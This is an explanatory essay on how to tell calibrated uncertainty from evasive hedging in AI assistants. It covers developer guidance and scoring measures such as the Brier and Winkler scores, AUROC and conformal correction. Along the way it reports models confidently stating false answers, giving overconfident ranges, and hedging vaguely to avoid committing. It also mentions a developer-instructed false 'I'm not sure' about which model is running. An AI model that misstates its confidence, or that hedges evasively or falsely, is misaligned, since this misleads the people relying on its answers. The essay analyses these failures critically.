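# Telling calibrated uncertainty apart from evasive hedging in AI assistants' answers

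## Two ways of being unsure

AI assistants often receive questions they cannot settle, either because they lack the facts or because nobody has them yet. An assistant can then state how unsure it is. Its uncertainty is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. It can also hedge, which means using words that weaken its commitment to a claim. Hedging becomes evasive, roughly, when it conveys less than the assistant could support and stays the same however sure the assistant is.

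Suppose a homeowner asks how long her kitchen renovation will take. One assistant says it will probably take three to five months, adds that it is 80% confident in this range, and names a slow building permit as the main risk. Another says the timeline depends on many factors and she should consult a professional.

With the range answer, she can arrange to cook elsewhere until November. The 80% leaves a 20% chance that the work finishes either earlier or later than the range, so the chance of it running past five months is at most 20%. If that is too risky for her, she can delay the start. She also knows to call the permit office first. If the work continues into an eighth month, she has some reason to trust the assistant less next time, but only some, because it told her to expect a miss one time in five.

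Nothing in the vague answer is false, but it fits a job of three weeks as well as one of two years, so no outcome could prove it wrong. She probably should talk to a professional, but the answer gives her no figure to compare with the contractor's estimate.

The range has to be based on what the assistant knows. If it knows nothing about the size of the kitchen, the town or the plumbing, it may only be able to support a range of two to nine months, or it may do better to ask a question first. Even a range that wide rules out three weeks, which the vague answer doesn't.

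### How an assistant arrives at an answer

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

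The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces many false statements to this stage. The text isn't labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows consistent patterns, but no pattern predicts a pet's birthday, so the model can produce a wrong date that looks as plausible as the right one.

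A pretrained model only continues text. Developers train it to behave like an assistant by showing it good answers and then reinforcing its own answers that score well. OpenAI, for instance, uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. A program can often score answers in mathematics or code by checking the result, but it can't check an estimate like "three to five months" on the day the homeowner asks.

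For open questions of that kind, developers use preference tuning. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual setup, the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The score reflects what raters like in an answer. They don't know how long the kitchen took, so if they prefer a confident tone, the assistant can learn to use one.

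A model's "confidence" can mean two things. Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is by an internal measure, usually how often it gives the same answer when asked again. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds to a reader, in words or in a number. The two can differ widely. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot three times for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, the chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The inconsistency is a sign of low intrinsic confidence, but a reader who asked only once would have seen no sign of it.

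Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want the confidence a model expresses in each answer to match how consistently it would give that answer. "I am confident" should mean that the model would likely give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it would likely give a conflicting one. This would not make the answers true, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer a hundred times. They call such cases honest mistakes and think only more knowledge will fix them.

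### Four responses to doubt

An assistant in doubt about the kitchen has more than two options.

| Response | About the kitchen | Gives an estimate | Admits its own doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | "It will take four months." | Yes | No |
| Qualified answer | "Probably three to five months, 80% confident; permits are the main risk." | Yes | Yes |
| Open "I don't know" | "I don't know how long yours will take." | No | Yes |
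| Vague answer | "It depends on many factors; consult a professional." | No | No |

The vague answer attributes the doubt to the subject's many factors and leaves the homeowner unsure whether the assistant could have given her a figure. This justifies the last cell, which may look harsh because the answer sounds modest.

Guessing and abstaining (openly declining to answer) are the easiest to compare with numbers. OpenAI gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini two points higher, even though its error rate is 49 points higher.

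A model that abstains whenever it is unsure also withholds answers that would have been right. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend a third option, the qualified answer, and would use the word "hallucination" only for errors that a model states with confidence. One can object that a hedged wrong answer is still wrong, and that a homeowner who plans around it loses just as much. So the redefinition is useful only if the hedge changes what she does, say by making her keep a month in reserve.

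In its SimpleQA figures, OpenAI counts a response as an abstention when it gives no specific answer. By that definition, "it depends on many factors" belongs in the same category as an honest "I don't know".

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, each publish a document on how their models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) asks the assistant to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence the user's behavior. The kitchen question easily meets that condition. The Model Spec also asks the assistant to be more explicit when the doubt is greater or a mistake would do more harm.

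The same edition ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI gives only the order, which doesn't settle when to hedge. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, and suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3 (made-up numbers). A confident answer then scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, a hedged answer p − (1 − p), and no answer 0. Not answering is best when p is below 1/2, hedging between 1/2 and 2/3, and confidence above 2/3. If the last two scores are instead −2 and −2.1, the order stays the same, but hedging is not the best choice at any p.

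The ranking also has no category for vague answers. "It depends on many factors" is true, so a lenient grader could count it as a hedged right answer, one step above "I don't know". OpenAI addresses this with examples. When a user asks why one company wants to acquire another, OpenAI considers it a violation to reply that it's hard to say and all just speculation. The approved reply describes what reports suggest, offers possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. On a difficult math problem, "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, while admitting failure after real attempts is a minor issue.

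OpenAI's examples also treat misplaced hedges as faults. One pair concerns MD5 hashes, which are codes that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" is all over the web and the model has memorized it, so the approved answer simply states it. Opening with "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue. The model has not memorized the hash of "gremlin", so the approved answer is "I'm not sure" plus the name of a tool that will compute it. Giving an incorrect hash after "I believe it's" is a violation. Naming the tool is more useful than saying "consult a professional", because the tool will settle the question.

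The range answer would only partly meet OpenAI's guidance. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI asks for round numbers and approximate terms, and allows ranges where appropriate. But by default the assistant should avoid percentages and confidence intervals and use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", unless the user or developer asks for numbers. So "about three to five months, depending mostly on the permit" is fine, but the assistant should give the 80% only if asked. I suspect many people prefer it that way. Without a probability, though, nobody can check over many such answers whether the ranges hold as often as they should.

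OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of August 18, 2026, which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current edition came out on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also drops much of the detailed style guidance. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The general demand for honesty about uncertainty clearly remains, but the ranking and the default against percentages are best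 cited with their 2025 date.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dated January 21, describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic gives it a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the constitution's components of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and it rules out what it calls epistemic cowardice, meaning deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or to placate someone.

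That definition depends on motive, so it is hard to apply to the kitchen renovation example. Renovation timelines are not controversial, and the vague answer placates nobody. The vagueness may be a habit left over from training, and nobody can infer a motive from an answer's text. OpenAI's acquisition example is easier to use as a test because a grader needs only the question and the reply.

An explicit "I don't know" isn't always sincere either. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI lets a developer instruct the assistant to tell users it doesn't know which model it runs on, and marks "I'm not sure" as the compliant reply.

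Models also may not follow their published standards. Anthropic concedes on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude might not always live up to the document. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts drawn from all parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded all the answers, including its own. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. These are averages over everything from conflicting instructions to tone, so a model could score 89% and still hedge badly.

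### Why the number of hedges is the wrong target

Suppose an assistant gives a hundred answers, 75 right and 25 wrong. If its developer removes every hedge, the wrong answers will sound as firm as the right ones, and readers will rely on them. Adding "I may be mistaken" to all hundred makes the right answers sound as doubtful as the wrong ones, so readers will either discount good information or learn to skip the phrase. Under both policies, the wording gives readers no way to tell which answers deserve more doubt. Yona and colleagues make the same point about uniform hedging, which can match the overall error rate and still be uninformative about a particular answer.

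Developers adjust how much their models hedge. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduces unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and described both as matters of tone and conversational flow. This could well be an improvement, but judging that requires knowing which caveats the update removed, not only how many.

Counting hedging words can be badly misleading, as the kitchen answers show. The range answer contains "probably", "80% confident" and a warning about permits, while the vague answer contains only one "depends". A filter that penalized hedging words would score the vague answer higher, and a developer who used it to edit the range answer would end up with "It will take four months."

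## Calibration, and why it is not enough

A developer could check whether an assistant is calibrated instead of counting its hedges. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Checking this takes many answers, because one kitchen renovation that overruns the assistant's 80% range proves little.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers often start with a reliability diagram. They group a model's answers by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plot the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

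Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, drew such a diagram for a small language model trained to forecast news events. The model's points lay close to the diagonal for probabilities below 50%, but above that it was overconfident. Forecasts it gave 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right only 44% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each group *b*, it takes the gap between the share of right answers, acc(b), and the average confidence, conf(b), and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

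ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. Suppose an overconfident speaker states 100% confidence in fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence in another fifty, of which 15 are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, and each group has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model had an ECE of 0.093. ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped, because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a wide group, while a very narrow group has too few answers to give a reliable frequency.

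The Brier score is computed without grouping answers. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The overconfident speaker scores 1 on each of the five errors it was certain about, and 0.25 on each of its fifty answers at 50%, right or wrong. The total over 100 answers is 17.5, so its Brier score is 0.175.

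The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scores tempted forecasters into "hedging", by which he meant announcing something other than what they expected in order to score better. His score removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but announces *q*, the score she should expect is

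p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change p(1 − p), and the other part is zero only when q equals p, so she gets the best expected score by being honest. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some developers now include the Brier score in training rewards.

### Two calibrated speakers

In another example with 100 questions, two speakers each get 60 right. Speaker A gives 60% confidence every time. Speaker B gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and gives 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero.

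Only B's confidence helps a listener decide what to check. She can act on the answers at 90% and look up the ones at 30%. She learns from A that four answers in ten are wrong, but not which ones. The Brier score reflects this difference. A's penalty is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, which averages 0.24. B's penalty averages 0.15.

Brier had made a similar comparison. He scored ten real forecasts of rain at 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who announced 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have received a worse score, 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice what today's formula gives.) He also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

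Language models can come close to being speaker A. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 open-weight models on science and mathematics questions. One of its reliability diagrams shows no meaningful relationship between confidence and correctness, yet has a lower ECE than another in which confidence clearly rises with correctness. This can happen when a model gives nearly all its answers the same high confidence. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence and gets 93% right has an ECE of 0.02, which mostly reflects how easy the questions were. Müller and colleagues recommend reporting ECE only alongside the diagram and other measures.

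### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the answers by stated confidence. Let p_k be the confidence in group *k*, o_k the share of right answers in that group, and ō the share of right answers overall. Then:

- calibration term = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − p_k)²
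- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The calibration term is zero for a perfectly calibrated speaker. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the overall average, so it is zero for anyone whose confidence never varies. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers. With 60 right out of 100, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both speakers.

Speaker A's score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Speaker B's two groups each lie 0.3 from the average, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and its score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. The 0.09 difference between their scores comes entirely from resolution.

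The overconfident speaker gets the same answers right as B, in the same two groups of fifty. Its resolution is also 0.09, but its calibration term is 0.025, so its Brier score is 0.175. That is still much better than A's 0.24, but a developer who chose between the two by ECE would pick A.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the parts a practical meaning. Replace each stated confidence with the share of answers that turned out right at that confidence. The calibration term is the amount by which this correction improves the Brier score. For the overconfident speaker, 100% becomes 90% and 50% becomes 30%, which turns it into speaker B. The same correction does nothing for A, because its 60% is already accurate. The forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule: in principle, statistics can always correct calibration afterwards,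 but such a correction cannot improve resolution. (The correction does require a record of past answers to similar questions.)

Calibration can get worse while resolution improves. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (2017), Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen asked people for the probabilities of events such as basketball results. Those who saw an event as knowable, rather than random, gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1. In the three studies where accuracy could be scored, these more extreme probabilities were associated with worse calibration and better resolution, with no reliable change in overall Brier scores.

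### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination, which forecasters call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Research on language models usually measures it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

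Speaker B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties. Counting each tie as half, B's AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. All of A's pairs are ties, so A's AUROC is 0.5.

| Speaker | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
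| B: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Overconfident: 100% or 50% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.175 | 0.81 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the overconfident speaker scores as well as B. Researchers disagree about whether that is a strength. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the numbers that models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that AUROC does not measure whether the numbers themselves are accurate, which makes it less useful for deployment. I think that depends on how the confidences are used. A program that sends the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human reviewer needs only the order, but the homeowner needs answers given with 80% confidence to be right about 80% of the time.

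Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models with strong discrimination but poor calibration (a high ECE). *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a persistent trade-off between calibration and discrimination among methods for estimating a reasoning model's confidence.

Discrimination also depends on when the model gives its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 on mathematics when it stated its confidence before solving the problem, and 0.79 when it did so afterwards. Answering first helped models only modestly on factual recall.

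### The cost in lost answers

An assistant can reduce its errors by declining the questions it is least sure of. Discrimination determines how many right answers it loses by doing so. If speaker B declines every question it rates at 30%, its wrong answers fall from 40 to 5, and it loses 15 of its 60 right answers. Speaker A has no way to choose which questions to decline, so it would have to decline at random and would lose seven-eighths of its right answers to get down to 5 wrong ones.

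Yona and colleagues argue that models still state falsehoods with confidence because avoiding them would mean discarding many right answers. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave right and wrong answers overlapping ranges of confidence. They then corrected the confidences until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any remaining loss of right answers had to come from weak discrimination between right and wrong ones. With an AUROC (a measure of discrimination) of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

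The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model would give about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and decline the other 59, so about one in eight of its answers would be wrong. To get the error rate among its answers down to 5%, it would have to discard roughly 97% of its right answers. The exact figure means little because it depends on the extreme end of confidence distributions that Yona and colleagues chose for illustration, but the loss of right answers clearly rises fast as the allowed error rate falls.

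Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on how well real models discriminate, and found that AUROC for realistic factual questions clusters between 0.70 and 0.85. One of their main sources, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), describes a method of asking a model the same question ten times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups. A wide spread predicts an error. The average AUROC was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, but the method misses any mistake that the model repeats consistently. Yona and colleagues also cite a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

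Farquhar and colleagues' 30 combinations used older models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters), and today's leading models may do better. But the AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across those models, so greater size alone didn't help much.

Yona and colleagues present more recent evidence from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors did so by often declining to answer, which also lost them correct answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. Yona and colleagues also cite a training method that taught models to confess deliberate safety violations but didn't carry over to factual errors. They think this suggests that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. Based on these results, they conjecture that models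 may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly.

### Could better probes close the gap?

Yona and colleagues themselves consider the objection that the model may contain the information but current methods fail to extract it. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier they train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether its answer is right.

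Two papers give this view some support. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that when a model's standard answer to a trivia question was wrong, it could often produce the right one at least once in repeated attempts. The model therefore had the knowledge in some form, though a right answer among thirty is useful only if there is a way to identify it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a model's activations clearly showed that it was computing from corrupted input, but its stated confidence reflected little more than whether the output looked plausible.

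Probes do best in mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs on one set of problems and tested them on competition problems. AUROC was 0.89 for one version of Qwen3-8B, against 0.75 for the best alternative measure of confidence, and 0.93 against 0.87 for a version with extra training in calibration. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) also reports 0.93 for arithmetic, using activations from before the model began its answer. At that level, an assistant that declined the doubtful questions would withhold few right answers.

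The results for forecasting are mixed. On the news-forecasting model, Sarfati and colleagues' probe cut the ECE from 0.093 to 0.044 but had the same AUROC as the model's stated confidence, 0.76. In Murphy's terms, it improved calibration but not resolution. On two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probes discriminated better, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 against 0.67 and 0.69 for stated confidence. Some of that advantage could have come from reasoning text that revealed the answer or the confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the gain remained clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

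Results for factual questions vary widely. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) predicted errors from a few neurons in the small model Gemma 3 4B, with an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from Google searches. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes on the larger Gemma 3 27B reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from the model's calibrated output probabilities.

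Probes also tend to do worse on unfamiliar data, which matters because users ask about all kinds of subjects. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) finds that training a probe on many datasets helps it generalize, and takes this as evidence that models have a shared internal representation of truth. Yona and colleagues doubt that any such representation covers rare facts.

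A probe might respond to whether an answer is true, or only to whether the model would judge its own answer to be true. A probe of the second kind will miss wrong answers that the model judges to be true. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds apart, using answers where the truth and the model's own yes-or-no judgment disagree.

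Better probes could plausibly close most of the gap in mathematics, where a mistake often conflicts with the rest of the working. A wrong birthday may not conflict with anything else in the model. If the training text had the wrong date, the model may process it just like a correct one, in which case no probe could tell them apart. Yona and colleagues' pessimism therefore seems reasonable for rare facts, although "fundamentally" is too strong a word for evidence that comes mostly from small or old models.

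### The same hedge on every answer

An assistant that adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer does in words what speaker A does. If readers take the phrase to mean about 60%, and 60% of the answers are right, the assistant is perfectly calibrated. That match is partly luck, because the phrase has no fixed value and the assistant's accuracy changes with the questions. On easy questions, where it gets 95% right, the same phrase makes it underconfident.

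If an assistant attaches the same hedge to every answer, the hedge doesn't discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, whether or not it matches the assistant's average accuracy. Every pair of answers is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the resolution is 0. Recalibration can't help, because a reader who works out how often the hedged answers are correct learns only the assistant's average accuracy. A developer who rewards only low calibration error could therefore end up with an assistant that hedges everything equally.

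## Interval answers: containing the truth and staying narrow

The measures so far treat an answer as right or wrong. But how long a kitchen renovation takes is a quantity, so an assistant can give an interval answer, which consists of a lower bound, an upper bound and the probability that the true value lies between them.

If a developer collects a hundred answers like "three to five months, 80% confident", about eighty of the ranges should contain the truth. If only fifty do, the assistant was overconfident. The developer can't check "it depends on many factors" this way, because no finishing date would prove it wrong.

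### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of interval answers that contain the true value. If a speaker gives 90% ranges, coverage should be close to 90%. Luck alone can move a perfectly calibrated speaker's coverage six points either way over 100 questions, but over 1,000 questions, a gap of more than two points is reason to suspect miscalibration.

An interval's width is its upper bound minus its lower bound. Width has to be measured along with coverage because coverage alone is easy to game. As Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" always includes the true value. But that answer rules nothing out, like "it depends".

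A speaker can hit a 90% coverage target exactly by giving the unlimited range on nine questions out of ten and an absurd range on the tenth, such as a renovation that takes between one and two seconds. The reader learns nothing about any of the ten. A developer who checks for coverage above the target could catch a speaker who gives the unlimited range every time, since that produces 100% coverage, but not this one. The speaker who says 60% every time poses the same problem.

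Judging by width alone fails too, because the narrowest range is a single number, which is almost always wrong.

### The Winkler score

The statistician Robert Winkler published a score in 1972 that combines the two. For a range from *l* to *u*, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth lies outside the range)

Here α is the chance of a miss that the speaker allows. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better.

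One of Qin and Andriushchenko's questions asks how many deaths from the crash of Air India Flight 171 would be confirmed by October 2025. The answer is 260.

| 90% range | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 240 to 250 | 10 | 10 | 10 + 20 × 10 = 210 |

The range of 240 to 250 misses the answer, but it still beats 0 to 1,000, which contains the answer but is nearly useless. If the answer had been 300, the narrow range would have scored 1,010 and lost to the wide one. A range of 255 to 265 would have scored only 10. Because a lucky guess can beat an honest range on a single question, only the average score over many questions is informative.

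On average, a speaker gets the best score by being honest. Raising her upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it also reduces the penalty by 20 if the truth lies above the bound. So she should keep raising the bound while she thinks there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that the truth is higher, and stop when that chance falls to 5%. The same reasoning puts 5% below the lower bound. Her best range therefore runs from her real 5th percentile to her real 95th, which makes the Winkler score a proper scoring rule.

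Overstating confidence can worsen the expected score much more than understating it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Her honest range, 5 to 95, has an expected score of 95. The full range of 0 to 100 scores 100, only slightly worse. If she pretends to know more and says 40 to 60, her expected score is 340.

The penalty also grows with the confidence a speaker claims. Each unit by which the truth falls outside the range adds 10 to the score at 80% confidence, 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%. If the kitchen takes six months, the assistant's 80% range of three to five months scores 2 + 10 = 12, while the cautious "two to nine months" scores 7.

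Qin and Andriushchenko apply the score to logarithms so that a question about millions of people doesn't far outweigh one about months. Ranges of 200 to 300 and 2 million to 3 million then count as equally wide, because in both cases the upper bound is 1.5 times the lower one.

### When 99% means the same as 90%

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test of 1,000 Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates. Only the order of magnitude matters. For example, the answer to how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania is 13, meaning 10 to the power of 13. The models had to give the lowest and highest plausible powers of ten at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. Half the questions were for fitting corrections and half for testing.

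Epstein and colleagues tested small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model (named as Grok-3-mini in their text but Grok 4 Fast in their results). On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. Three open-weight models, the largest of them Qwen2.5-32B, were also overconfident.

Asking for more confidence hardly helped. The middle column below gives the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's ranges.

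| Requested level | Ranges the model stated | Sets built from its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

A reader who sees "99%" on one of these ranges should trust it no more than if it had "90%" on it.

Epstein and colleagues propose a hypothesis for the plateau, which they call a perception tunnel. The model's knowledge would support a broad distribution of possible answers, but each time someone asks, the model uses only a slice of that distribution and treats it as the whole, cutting off the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range will contain the truth in about 64% of cases (0.99 × 65%), and a 90% range in about 59%. Coverage can't exceed 65%, whatever level the user requests.

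That roughly fits the figures, but a simpler explanation would too. The models may have learned to write ranges of a customary width, whatever percentage the prompt contains. Training on human ratings could encourage this, because people often prefer a narrow range that misses to a wide one that doesn't. Repeating each question many times could help tell these explanations apart. The bounds will move around if the model works from a different slice each time, but may hardly move if the width is only a habit. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their hypothesis, a suitable percentile of the repeated lower bounds and another of the upper bounds converge on the correct range. They describe a related method based on repeated sampling but did not test it because of its cost.

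The last column of the table suggests that GPT-4o-mini was more uncertain than its stated ranges implied. Epstein and colleagues had it answer with a single integer, then used its first-token probabilities to collect the most likely integers until their combined probability passed the requested level. These sets contained the truth far more often than the stated ranges did, but their extra width worsened the Winkler score at the 90% level, from 27.9 to 33.3. At 99%, the score improved from 238 to 191.

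### Reading the spread from inside the model

A probe can also recover this kind of uncertainty. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (March 2026), Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had an older model, Llama-2-7B, continue series of numbers. They sampled 100 continuations of each series to see how widely the model's predictions varied, then trained a probe to predict that spread from the model's internal activations before it had written any digits.

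The probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own samples on artificial data and 88.5% on real series, such as airline passenger numbers. Coverage fell to 82% on datasets the probe had not seen in training, and to 68% for a probe trained only on artificial series.

These percentages measure agreement with the model's own predictions (its intrinsic confidence), not with the true values. Still, for this model and task, information about how much its predictions would vary was available before it answered, so the model could have used it to set an interval.

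### Conformal adjustment

Developers can also correct ranges from the outside, using a record of past misses. The method is called conformal prediction, and Epstein and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Collect the model's ranges for *n* questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the truth lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer bound as a negative number.
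3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Extend both ends of every new range by that amount.

With 99 past questions and a 90% target, step 3 picks the 90th distance. If that distance is two powers of ten, the method extends every new range by that much at each end. If it is negative, the past ranges were too wide, and the method shrinks the new ones.

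If the old and new questions could be shuffled together without changing anything statistically, coverage will on average be at least 90%, even if the model was poorly calibrated to begin with. On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to each requested level. It also improved the average Winkler score by 25% for the 90% ranges and 59% for the 99% ranges, so the gain in coverage outweighed the added width.

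Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found that larger models' intervals also needed correcting. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Coverage was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. After a conformal correction that rescaled each interval in proportion to its original width, coverage was close to 95% in most cases.

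Some of that shortfall may come from the prompts' wording. In one prompt, the model had to estimate the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious and give "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, that phrase often refers to a survey's sampling error, which is small when thousands of people took part. A model that interpreted it this way would give a narrow range even if its estimate were a guess.

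A conformal correction, like any recalibration, adds no information about which questions are hard. Epstein and colleagues' version adds the same amount to every range, including ranges that were already wide enough. Misses on questions about pennies and tennis balls also don't show how much to widen a range for a question about a kitchen.

### Forecasts of news events

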